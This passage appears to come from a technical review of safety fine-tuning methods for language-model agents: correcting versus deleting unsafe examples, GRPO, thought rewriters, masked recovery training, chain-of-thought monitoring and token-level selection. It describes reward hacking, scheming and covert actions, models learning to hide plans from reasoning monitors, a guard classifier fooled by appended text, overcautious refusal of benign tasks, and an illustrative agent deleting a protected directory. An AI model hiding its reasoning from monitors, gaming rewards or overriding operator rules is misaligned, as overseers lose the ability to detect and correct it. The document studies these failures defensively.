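Correcting a quarter of the bad answers lowered the rate by 7.3 percentage points more than deleting them (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). Correcting half lowered it by 12.3 points more than deleting them (interval 10.0 to 14.5). Correction also improved the model's answers to new medical questions, which scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher than with deletion when a quarter of the bad answers were treated. In a separate check on some of the models, scores on multiple-choice medical exams barely changed with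 either the damage or the repair.

Repetition of the remaining bad answers can't explain the result. Deletion shortened the dataset but not the training, so the model saw each remaining bad answer more often. But in the runs with half the bad answers deleted, the model trained on a bad answer about 4,570 times, counting repeats. In the runs with a quarter corrected, it did so 5,137 times and still ended up less misaligned.

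The result held in two other settings. With Gemma-4-12B and the same medical data, correcting a quarter of the bad answers beat deleting them by 5.1 points. With Qwen and risky financial advice, the advantage was 14.9 points, though the interval was wide, from 3.4 to 26.4.

Epifano also trained a model on examples of exploiting loopholes in how tasks were scored. Replacing a quarter of these examples with honest answers lowered the model's score for such behaviour by 21.0 points out of 100 compared with deleting them, which had no effect. The analysis plan required a reduction of more than 21.3 points, so Epifano records the comparison as unresolved. The model never became broadly misaligned, so this test concerns only the behaviour it was trained on.

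### Comparisons that three runs could not settle

Epifano counts a difference as established only if all three runs agree on its direction and p is below 0.05. Several useful comparisons did not meet that standard:

- Correcting 10% of the bad answers gave a rate 3.6 points lower than deleting them, but p was 0.10.
- Deleting 25% lowered the rate by 1.7 points compared with leaving everything in. The interval ran from a reduction of 5.4 points to an increase of 2.0, so deletion may have helped a little.
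- Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping their bad advice raised the rate by 1.2 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 3.3. This is what one would expect if the correct content matters, but the test is too imprecise to prove it.
- Correct answers that came with the dataset did about as well as the newly written ones. The difference was 0.3 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 3.1.

It's also unclear how much it matters whether the correct answers are to the same prompts as the bad ones. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between deletion and correction. This treatment also fell between the other two in a second set of three runs. Its advantage over deletion met the standard only in the second set, and its disadvantage against correction only in the first.

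So the pipeline may make up for a missed example by correcting enough similar ones. In a repair experiment that supports this, Epifano trained the models with a 28.5% rate for another 107 steps. Training on correct answers to the original prompts lowered the rate to 2.4%, correct answers to other medical prompts to 2.5%, and ordinary chat to 14.9%. But these models may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the harmful training data, which Epifano did not test.

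The untouched dataset trains the model on unsafe text as if it were correct, while deletion drops that text from the loss. Consistent with this, the untouched dataset gave the worst results, deletion was at most slightly better, and correction was clearly best.

These effects may differ in size in an agent pipeline. Epifano deleted examples from a dataset of deliberately bad advice, and at least half of that advice stayed in the training data. A safety pipeline that drops one unsafe output normally has no such text left to train the model toward bad behavior. The experiment also changed whole answers and tested no tool calls, so it supports correcting unsafe examples but can't show which tokens to correct.

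Epifano reviews earlier results on deletion, which are mixed. Engels and Nanda found in 2026 that dropping a small set of prompts had almost no effect on two traits of a Gemini model, while replacing the responses removed both traits. But Jaburi and colleagues found in 2025 that deleting the examples that most influenced misaligned answers reduced misalignment. Deletion may work better when a developer can find the most influential examples, though Epifano's attempt to locate them failed on new data.

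### When every sampled response is unsafe

Reinforcement learning can leave an unsafe decision uncorrected in a less obvious way. Chen and colleagues studied Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where r_i is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

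If all the responses to a prompt are unsafe and get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The model then gets no signal to change its decision, just as if the pipeline had dropped the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests with safe-or-unsafe rewards, half of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe.

If GRPO samples a group of unsafe responses and their rewards differ, the highest-scoring one gets a positive advantage. Suppose a reward model gives four unsafe responses scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The last one gets an advantage of about 1.73. A safe response with a score of 1.0 in its place would get the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO would therefore reinforce a slightly less harmful answer as strongly as a safe one.

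Chen and colleagues make this argument but don't measure how often this happens. Reinforcing a less harmful response can also move the model toward safer behavior, and later groups may contain a safe response. But if the model almost never declines, GRPO may keep reinforcing some ways of complying over others.

The other terms in the loss can make this worse. Many versions of GRPO include a KL term that keeps the model near its original behaviour and an entropy term that rewards variety. When the advantages are all zero, only these two terms remain. For a set of unsafe responses with equal rewards, Chen and colleagues show that the best solution is

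$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

where π_ref is the original model's probability for response y, and the two λ values are the weights of the KL and entropy terms. With equal weights, α is 0.5. If the original model chose between two harmful answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, training would move it towards 75% and 25%. The model would become more varied without becoming safer. In the preliminary tests, unsafe responses to difficult prompts stayed common and grew more diverse in meaning.

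### What a safe reference adds

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Beacon, adds a safe reference response for every harmful prompt and trains the model on the whole response, including the reasoning. This gives the model a safe decision to learn even when all its own samples are unsafe. Beacon also discards the pairs of responses whose advantages differ least, uses separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts, and applies the retention term to benign prompts.

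The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with and without the safe reference.

| Version | Average safety error | Over-refusal on XSTest | Safe responses to harmful prompts during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding pairs only | 5.16% | 10.20% | 24.34% |
| Discarding pairs, with safe reference | 2.36% | 14.40% | 49.74% |
| Full method without safe reference | 4.68% | 1.60% | 50.38% |
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.20% | 50.64% |

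The safe reference more than halved the safety error in both comparisons. Adding it on its own increased over-refusal by about four points, but adding the separate rewards and the retention term more than reversed that increase. Its effect on responses during training is less clear, because the full method produced almost the same share of safe responses without it.

In the main results, Chen and colleagues average the error over four benchmarks, including XSTest. An over-refusal rate of 14.40% on XSTest would alone add 3.6 points to that average, but the reported average is 2.36%. The second row must use a different average or contain a mistake, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

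Beacon trains on the safe reference for every harmful prompt, even when the model's own responses were all safe. It therefore supports giving the model a full safe target when its decision is wrong, but doesn't show that a pipeline can safely skip the other prompts. Chen and colleagues did not test a selective version, which would add the reference only when at least one response was unsafe.

### Correcting one decision and keeping the rest

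*The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) tested a partial correction directly, though for AI tutoring, not safety. It asked models to plan five learning activities for a student and make five decisions about each, such as how difficult the content should be and how much support to give. A metric scored each decision from −1 to 1 by how well it suited the student, then averaged the scores.

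The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 589 cases in two ways. In the first, they corrected every decision to the highest-scoring option. In the second, they corrected one kind of decision per example and left the others in the target unchanged.

| Decisions corrected | Average score on the 589 cases |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.185 |
| All | 0.40 |
| Content difficulty only | 0.20 |
| Type of task only | 0.24 |
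| Level of support only | 0.25 |
| Type of student engagement only | 0.10 |

The researchers emphasise that partial correction recovered at most about a third of the gain, but correcting one decision out of five should recover only about a fifth on average. Two of the four versions recovered more than a fifth and one recovered less. The fourth, which corrected only the type of engagement, scored below the original model.

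The targets in the partial version contained both corrected and uncorrected decisions. If the loss covered all of them, training would have reinforced the uncorrected ones, which might explain why one version got worse. But each version had only one training run, and Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz have not released the targets, so the cause is unknown.

Correcting everything caused a different problem by making the plans repetitive. The metric scored each activity separately, so repeating the same choices five times earned the best possible score, and the fully corrected model did this in every case. When 31 trained educators rated plans for the 30 lowest-scoring cases, the average rating fell from 4.46 out of 5 before correction to 3.03 after it. The generic descriptions in the corrected plans may explain part of the fall. The educators didn't rate the partly corrected plans,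 so their ratings can't show whether correcting one decision produced better teaching.

The study has limited relevance to safety, because a poorly chosen learning activity is not an unsafe decision, and the metric had no category for harm. Its most useful lesson is that full correction, though the cautious choice when the model's decision may be wrong, also trains the model on every flaw in the target. If safety targets all refuse in the same way, for example, an agent could learn to stop whenever a request looks familiar.

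### Safeguards against missed unsafe decisions

A developer can decide how many safe samples to require by comparing the harm from the two kinds of mistake. If missing an unsafe state does harm M and correcting a safe one does harm N, the pipeline should correct a state when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds N/(M + N). If a miss is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary correction, the threshold is about 4.8%.

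In the earlier example, 20% of states are unsafe in 30% of runs. If the judge makes no mistakes, a state that gives one safe sample still has about a 15% chance of being one of them, so the pipeline should correct it or keep sampling. After five safe samples, the chance is about 4%, which is low enough to leave the state alone. An agent that can delete data or move money would justify a lower threshold and more samples.

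The same reasoning supports full correction when the judge is unsure about the decision, provided the target has passed its own check.

The developer should also audit the examples the pipeline left uncorrected. A person or a different judge should generate new outputs from a random sample of the states in these examples and read each output in full. If 60 randomly chosen states each produce one safe output, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of outputs from the uncorrected states are unsafe. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 states, again with only safe outputs. A separate audit of the action-only examples would catch cases where the pipeline fixed the action but missed the decision.

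After training, the developer should sample the uncorrected states again and compare their unsafe rate with the rate before training. Corrections to similar examples may have fixed some of the missed faults. Another round of training should fully correct the states that are still unsafe, preferably starting with the most harmful. In Epifano's main experiment, correcting the worst quarter of the bad answers lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter, although choosing the worst answers made no measurable difference with the financial advice.

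Until a state has passed these checks, the safest way to leave it uncorrected is to drop it from the loss. The pipeline should use the model's own output as a target only if it has passed the same review as other targets, and should apply the retention term only to requests and completions that someone has confirmed are benign.

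## Whether to rewrite, mask or leave flawed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If that reasoning ends in an unsafe decision, the pipeline has to choose what to do with the faulty text as well as with the action. Suppose the agent that was asked to delete `/root` reasons like this before issuing `rm -rf /root`:

> The user wants me to delete /root. The operator's rules protect that directory. The user insists, so the rule probably doesn't apply here. I'll run the command.

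The first two sentences are correct. The third contains the flaw, and the fourth follows from it. The pipeline has three options.

| Choice | Reasoning in the training example | Action | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the flaw | The first two sentences, then "The user's insistence doesn't change that, so I'll decline." | `finish` | All of the reasoning and the action |
| Mask the flaw and train the recovery | The first three sentences, then "Wait, insisting doesn't lift the rule, so I'll decline." | `finish` | Everything from "Wait" onwards |
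| Leave the reasoning alone | The original four sentences | `finish` | The action only |

These options affect different probabilities. If the model writes the flawed thought with probability q, and recovers from it before acting with probability r, then

$$P(\text{unsafe action})=q\,(1-r).$$

Rewriting lowers q, the chance that the model writes the flawed thought, while recovery training raises r, the chance that it recovers afterwards. Suppose the model writes the flawed thought in 30% of runs and never recovers. If rewriting cut q to 5%, the agent would delete the directory in 5% of runs. If recovery training instead raised r to 80%, the rate would be 6%. With both, it would be 1%. These figures are invented and assume that the two kinds of training don't interfere, but they show why it might help to combine them. Training on the action alone also makes a safe action more likely after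 the flawed thought, but it gives the model no reasoning that leads to that action.

### Rewriting each thought before the agent acts

Tool-using agents usually write a short thought, take an action, read the result and repeat. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, the aligner, to check each thought before the agent acts on it. The aligner reads the task, the names of the tools, the earlier thoughts and results, and the current thought. It returns the current thought, edited or unchanged, and the agent writes its action from that version. The agent's weights stay the same. In the deletion example, the aligner should keep the first two sentences and replace the others with a decision to decline, and the agent would then choose an action to match.

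To train the aligner, the researchers sorted thoughts from other models' runs into three groups. For a safe and useful thought, the target was the thought unchanged. For a thought that led towards harm, the target had the smallest change that would block or redirect it. For a thought that wrongly treated permitted work as unsafe, the target had the smallest change that would resume the work.

The loss covers every token of these targets uniformly. The selection happens when the targets are created, because they change little of each thought. Since the aligner receives the original thought as input, it can easily copy the unchanged words, so most of the loss should come from the edits.

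Yang and colleagues tested the aligner on families of four tasks that share tools and a workflow. In one family, the agent adds a $50,000 invoice to a budget log. In the "hard-benign" task, the instruction is to "inject a fabricated invoice", but only into a sandboxed log for testing. In the "covert-malicious" task, a request worded like a routine audit would put an altered invoice into the company's real financial system. The agent should complete the first task and block the second, so it can't rely on alarming words to tell them apart.

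Without the aligner, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the covert-malicious tasks but completed only 28.7% of the hard-benign ones. Models often fail hard-benign tasks because of caution rather than a lack of skill. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of these tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2%. However, the uncensored version blocked only 66.4% of the covert-malicious tasks, compared with 97.4% for the original.

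The aligner raised the completion of hard-benign tasks in all ten combinations of model and agent software, by 18.2 percentage points on average. It raised the blocking of covert-malicious tasks by 5.4 points on average, although blocking fell by less than a point in two combinations. The researchers also tried other defences on four of the models. Each cell below gives the share of hard-benign tasks completed, then the share of covert-malicious tasks blocked.

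| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-Nano-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% / 99.5% | 36.6% / 91.2% | 23.7% / 87.2% | 38.5% / 83.5% |
| Untrained rewriter | 46.7% / 87.6% | 56.4% / 89.7% | 38.9% / 88.6% | 41.9% / 83.9% |
| Thought-Aligner, an earlier rewriter trained for safety | 32.6% / 99.7% | 51.6% / 95.2% | 45.3% / 90.7% | 37.3% / 88.7% |
| GuardAgent, which blocks tool calls | 18.2% / 99.9% | 36.4% / 98.9% | 26.0% / 94.6% | 26.8% / 91.9% |
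| Trained aligner | 57.8% / 99.5% | 58.9% / 95.9% | 55.6% / 97.0% | 50.8% / 94.1% |

With GPT-5.5, the untrained rewriter accounted for 18 of the 29 points gained in completion, but it also let through 12 points more of the covert-malicious tasks. So having a second model rewrite a cautious agent's thoughts was enough to make the agent more willing to act, and training that model made the agent willing in the right cases.

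The aligner corrected both kinds of mistake in one family of school-bulletin requests. Without the aligner, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused to publish praise for a student because the request used words such as "penetrate" and "exploit". It then wrote and published a bulletin based on cultural stereotypes in response to a politely worded request. With the aligner, it published the praise and refused the other request before writing anything.

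One weak point in the results is that GPT-5.5's safety across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the aligner, even though it blocked as many covert-malicious tasks as before. If the four groups were equally large, its safety on the other three fell by about five points on average. Some of this drop may come from permitted tasks that the model used to refuse and now attempts with risky tool calls. A drop on the openly harmful tasks would be more worrying.

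The completion rates are also less certain than the blocking rates. A judge model scored helpfulness from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as a pass. When several people scored the same runs, they agreed on helpfulness only 49.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the risk of the tool calls. But the same judge scored the runs with and without the aligner, so inconsistent scoring is unlikely to explain gains of 20 or 30 points.

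### Rewriting the thoughts of agents that use a screen

Computer-use agents read screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. Collecting their unsafe thoughts on a real computer is risky because the agent might act on them, for example by deleting system files. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) therefore built a simulated computer out of text for their defence, *MirrorGuard*. A program tracks the files and windows, and a language model predicts what each action would change. The researchers wrote 1,288 task outlines for the simulator, most of which hide the risk inside ordinary-looking work.

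A judge model labelled every thought in the simulated runs as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 500, its labels agreed with human labels about 99% of the time. Safe thoughts stayed as they were, and another step rewrote the unsafe ones according to the type of risk, for example by refusing outright to create illegal content, or by stopping to ask before an operation the user couldn't undo. Each rewritten thought also had to include a check of the evidence, such as reading a file's details or a web address.

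This gave 24,383 training examples, 39.1% of them safe thoughts that the corrector should keep. The researchers trained the corrector, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on these examples. In use, it reads the screenshot and the agent's thought, and the agent continues from the corrected version.

The table shows the share of unsafe runs on two safety benchmarks, and how many of 39 benign tasks each agent refused with MirrorGuard in place.

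| Agent | RiOSWorld, before and after | OS-Harm, before and after | Benign tasks refused, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.9% → 7.7% | 34.5% → 2.7% | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.7% → 8.4% | 36.9% → 0.9% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.3% → 6.3% | 27.9% → 2.9% | 1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 47.2% → 14.5% | 5.5% → 0.0% | 3 |
| GUI-Owl | 57.1% → 19.2% | 30.0% → 6.4% | 3 |
| UI-TARS-V1.5 | 66.5% → 13.0% | 30.0% → 1.8% | 2 |

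These reductions are large, and they depended on the training. When the researchers gave the same instructions to a model ten times MirrorGuard's size but did not train it, UI-TARS was still unsafe in 48.4% of RiOSWorld runs.

The harm to ordinary work is harder to judge. MirrorGuard caused refusals in 5.13% of benign tasks on average, but Zhang and colleagues didn't use task completion as a measure because the agents completed so few tasks to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for instance, completes only about 4.4% of the tasks in the full benchmark within the 15 steps allowed. An agent could avoid refusing and still fail because a rewritten thought led it to make unnecessary checks. Yang and colleagues measured completed work, so their results are better evidence on this point.

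A rewriter also has to suit the kind of agent it corrects. When Zhang and colleagues tested the earlier Thought-Aligner, which was trained on agents that call tools through text, it caused refusals in 62.4% of benign tasks on average. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, it had helped three of four models complete more permitted work.

Neither the aligner nor MirrorGuard changes the agent's weights. Their results show that a better thought usually leads to a better action, but not how well an agent would learn to write such thoughts itself. A fine-tuning pipeline could train the agent on the corrected thought and the new action. It would then have to drop or regenerate the rest of the run, because the later results followed from the old action. The corrected thought would also differ from the agent's own reasoning, as targets written by another model usually do.

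### Why a flawed passage needs a mask

Rewriting trains the model to avoid the flaw but gives it no practice at recovering when the flaw appears anyway. Recovery training keeps the flawed passage in the text and trains only on what should come next. Pipelines for software agents treat mistaken steps similarly.

The mask is essential because the loss on each token depends only on the text before it. If the loss included "The user insists, so the rule probably doesn't apply here", training would make that sentence more likely after a deletion request. The "Wait" can't cancel this effect because it comes after the flawed sentence.

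In the earlier example, recovery training with a mask left q at 30% and raised r to 80%, so 6% of runs ended in deletion. If training without the mask raised r just as much but also doubled q to 60%, the rate would be 12%. That is still below the original 30%, so a developer who looked only at the safety score might not notice the loss of a quarter of the benefit. The flaw would also be more dangerous in an agent that acts between thoughts, because the recovery might come after the deletion.

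### From restarting an answer to recovering in the reasoning

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang et al., 2024) applied this idea to chat models by adding a reset token to the vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the surrounding program discards everything before it and shows the user only the new answer. Each training example contains a prompt, the opening of an unsafe answer, the reset token and a safe answer. A safety classifier checked that each opening was long enough to be recognisably unsafe. The loss covers the reset token and the safe answer, but not the unsafe opening.

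They then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. In the first set of pairs, the better answer began unsafely, reset and finished safely, while the worse one continued from the same opening without resetting. The worse answers in a second set taught the model not to abandon a safe answer for an unsafe one.

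DPO doesn't need an explicit mask here. If u is the unsafe opening, s the reset followed by the safe answer, and c the unsafe continuation, then

$$\log p(u,s\mid x)-\log p(u,c\mid x)=\log p(s\mid x,u)-\log p(c\mid x,u).$$

Both answers share the same opening, so its probability cancels out when they are compared. Training on the comparison therefore changes what the model does after the opening without directly making the opening more likely. The table shows the share of unsafe responses to 1,033 harmful prompts.

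| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 9.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 6.1% |

Fine-tuning on masked recoveries alone helped very little. Llama used the reset token on only 0.2% of the harmful prompts and Gemma on 2.4%. Adding DPO raised these figures to 49.9% and 60.6%. Since ordinary fine-tuning left only about 5% of Llama's responses unsafe, many of its resets were probably unnecessary. On harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful word by about a second. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests, and their scores on a general helpfulness test stayed about the same.

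Later work has had more success with supervised recovery training in reasoning models. In *STAR-S*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the recovery inside the reasoning, without a reset token. They first had a model respond to a request without any safety rules, and took part of its reasoning as a flawed opening. They then gave the model the rules and had it continue from that opening. If it still didn't refuse a harmful request, they tried again with a hint that the request was harmful and the reasoning so far might be wrong.

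A classifier kept the examples that refused harmful requests or helped with benign ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on these examples with the loss

$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(z,y\mid x,\hat z)\big]$$

where x is the request, ẑ the flawed opening, z the reasoning that recovers from it, and y the answer. Because ẑ appears only as a condition, the flawed opening has a mask of zero. The improved model wrote the recoveries for the next round, and the main results come from the second round.

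The table shows the average share of safe responses across six jailbreak benchmarks. The published tables list STAR-S's average for Qwen3-14B as both 94.15% and 95.81%. The six scores average 95.81%.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning guided by the same rules | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 95.8% |

Wu and colleagues also tested for over-refusal and found that, after STAR-S, the two models refused 11.6% and 14.1% of benign requests. When the researchers removed the rules about being helpful from the prompt that generated the training data, these rates rose to 15.9% and 18.7%, with almost no gain in safety. Average scores in mathematics, general knowledge and science stayed within half a point of the original models'.

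The training used only single-turn conversations, but it also helped when Qwen3-14B acted as an agent. On a benchmark of tool-using tasks, the model's safety score rose from 41.6% to 71.0%. This score doesn't measure how much legitimate work the agent still completed.

When the researchers left out the flawed openings, the model gave more unsafe responses to jailbreaks, so practising recovery seems to help. But this comparison doesn't test the effect of masking, which would require a third version with the flawed openings in both the text and the loss. The argument for masking them rests on how the loss works, and none of these studies measured how much harm training on them would do.

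Supervised recovery training may have worked better here than in 2024 for several reasons. Wu and colleagues took the flawed openings from the model's own reasoning, while the earlier openings came from an existing dataset. Their models also had room to reconsider before answering, and learned to do so in ordinary words instead of with a new token. The two studies used different models and attacks, so we can't tell from them which of these differences mattered.

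### The case for leaving reasoning alone

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning, often called its chain of thought (CoT), to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that plans to cheat, which a monitor can catch more easily if the model writes the plan down. Training that changes the reasoning could stop the model from writing down its plan without stopping it from planning to cheat. The reasoning would then be a poorer record of what drives the model's actions.

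OpenAI addressed this risk in September 2026 by publishing guidelines for reinforcement learning in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Evidence of damage is limited so far. Graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of OpenAI's recent training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor.

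This recommendation concerns rewards, which work differently from supervised targets. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. Suppose two runs delete `/root`. In one, the agent writes that the rule probably doesn't apply, and in the other it writes about routine maintenance. A grader that penalises the first thought scores the second run higher, so the agent learns to describe the deletion more innocently.

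In supervised fine-tuning, the training pipeline sets both the reasoning and the action in each target. A good target pairs a decision to decline with an action that ends the task, and never pairs an innocent explanation with a harmful action such as a deletion. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for hiding its plan, so supervised training on safe reasoning is less likely to undermine monitoring than rewarding reasoning that looks safe.

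Supervised training can still produce a misleading record. Liu and colleagues' agents learned to cite guidance that was no longer in their prompts. A model might likewise learn to write that it has checked the operator's rules when it has not.

To test whether training makes a monitored agent safer, a developer can count the unsafe actions that the monitor misses before and after training. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 30 of 100 runs, and its reasoning reveals the plan in 27 of them. After training, it acts unsafely in 5 of 100 runs, and its reasoning reveals the plan in 2. Training makes the agent much safer when it runs without a monitor, but the monitor misses 3 unsafe runs both before and after training, so all the improvement came from runs that the monitor was already catching.

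### The case for correcting an unsafe thought

An unsafe thought can lead to more than one unsafe action. Many agents keep their earlier thoughts in the conversation, so an agent that wrote "the rule probably doesn't apply here" will read that sentence again at the next step, even if training has taught it not to use `rm -rf /root`. Yang and colleagues changed only the agents' thoughts and found that their actions changed too, which supports this concern.

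Training on reasoning has also reduced deceptive behaviour. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

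Leaving unsafe reasoning in place can even damage the record that a developer hoped to protect. In the third row of the opening table, the agent writes "I'll run the command" and then calls `finish`. If the pipeline trains on that action, it teaches the agent to do something other than what it has just said. The mismatch is safe here, but a monitor relies on the agent's actions following from its reasoning. An agent trained this way may also write a safe plan and then carry out an unsafe one.

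### When each choice fits

Leaving the reasoning alone works best when it already ends in a safe decision and only the action is wrong. It also makes sense for small errors that don't affect the decision, such as miscounting the files in a directory. Correcting such errors would put more training pressure on the reasoning for little gain in safety.

Rewriting is better when the reasoning contains an unsafe decision and the pipeline can produce a checked replacement. The replacement should keep the correct sentences and change the reasoning where it went wrong. If the agent also refuses legitimate work, the training set should include corrections of overcautious thoughts, as Yang and colleagues' training set did.

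Masked recovery is most useful when the flaw is likely to recur despite other training. For example, a jailbreak may push the model into an unsafe opening, or a long task may give it many chances to go wrong. The flawed passages should come from the model's own outputs, and the recovery has to come before any action that can't be undone. After training, the developer should check how often the model makes the mistake as well as how often it recovers, because a higher recovery rate is less reassuring if the model also makes the mistake more often.

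A developer who can't retrain the agent, or doesn't want to train on its reasoning, can use a separate rewriter instead. This adds another model call to each step but leaves the agent's way of reasoning unchanged. The operator should log each thought before the rewriter edits it, because the edited version no longer shows what the agent was planning to do.

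## Selecting safety-relevant tokens automatically

Choosing between action-only and full correction is possible only if a program can find the boundary between an output's decision and its action. A chat answer often has no such boundary, since a harmful passage may sit inside useful advice. A pipeline can instead score every token and use the scores to select which tokens to train on.

Researchers have built such scores for two purposes. The first is to protect a safe model while a customer fine-tunes it on data that may contain harmful examples. That model already declines harmful requests, so the training only has to keep the data from changing this behavior. The second is to make a model that complies with harmful requests safer, which also requires a safe alternative to train it towards.

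### Masking the riskiest tokens in a customer's data

Li and colleagues, who developed TOSS, first looked at where fine-tuning on mixed data changes a model most. The largest shifts came in the first few tokens of a response, where the model stopped refusing and started complying. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but worse at the customer's task, because the openings of ordinary answers are useful for training. Some later tokens, which a fixed mask misses, also moved the model towards harm.

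TOSS therefore trains two reference models from the same starting model, one on harmful answers and one on good examples of the customer's task. A token's score is

$$s_t=\log p_{\text{harm}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\text{task}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the harm-trained model gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the task-trained model gives it 0.10, its score is ln(0.60/0.10), or about 1.79. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset by this score and masks the top 10%. Masking 10% of each example instead would leave 90% of a wholly harmful answer in the loss, and models trained that way were much less safe. Dropping whole examples by their average score also worked less well than masking individual tokens.

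The test data combined about 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each selectively trained model's answers to those of a model fine-tuned on every token. A score of 50% means no difference.

| Selection | Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | Harmful requests (Anthropic) | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 65.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
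| SEAL, which drops whole examples | 68.8% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 88.8% | 68.4% |
| TOSS with a refined harm-trained model | 93.8% | 88.9% | 68.9% |

For the last row, Li and colleagues twice retrained the harm-trained model, each time adding the examples that contained the highest-scoring tokens. Adding random examples instead brought no improvement. The gains were smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where TOSS won 69.9% of the HEx-PHI comparisons.

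The differences are large, but a win rate doesn't measure how often a model still complied. The reference models were also unusually well suited to the test. The harm-trained model learned from Anthropic's red-teaming data, which also supplied the harmful examples in the test dataset, and the task-trained model learned from a collection closely related to the ordinary examples. The score may therefore partly reflect which source an example came from, which would help less with harmful data from an unfamiliar source.

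### Scoring a response as it unfolds

A guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, can supply the score instead. Companies that offer fine-tuning can use one to filter out a customer's harmful examples, but a single label for a whole response is easy to manipulate. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) show a guard model correctly flagging a request for a script to attack a government database. When they added two sentences to the end of the response claiming it contained nothing harmful, the guard model labelled the example safe.

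The STAR score (Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response) rates a response's safety at every token, using only the text up to that point, so later text can't change earlier scores. The score can fall partway through, for example when a response opens with "Sorry, I cannot assist" and then gives the instructions anyway.

The accompanying loss, DSS, trains the model to imitate text scored as safe, using the ordinary next-token loss. For text scored as unsafe, it uses a KL divergence to keep the model's predictions close to those of a reference model. If those positions were masked instead, the model could drift there.

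Resisting change is useful here because the starting model is safe and the danger comes from the new data.

| Training | Safety on AdvBench | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.27% | 47.18% |
| Guard model filters out whole examples | 79.23% | 47.26% |
| Deep Token, an earlier token-level defence | 51.54% | 46.52% |
| DSS | 89.42% | 47.34% |

Peng and colleagues ran this comparison in a setting with a malicious customer and no trusted safe data. DSS beat filtering by about 10 points, but it differs from filtering in both the size of the unit it selects and the loss it applies to unsafe text, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

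### Constraining only the refusal words

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method that trains on every token of the customer's unaltered data. It applies its selection through an added KL term, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original on a short list of words.

To build the list, the researchers have a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. They then give its answers to both that model and its base version, which has had no safety training, and compare the probabilities the two assign to each vocabulary entry v:

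$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

PACT uses the 50 entries with the highest averages as its safety tokens. The top ten for Qwen2.5-7B are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". PACT applies the same 50 entries at every position, whereas TOSS and STAR select positions in a text.

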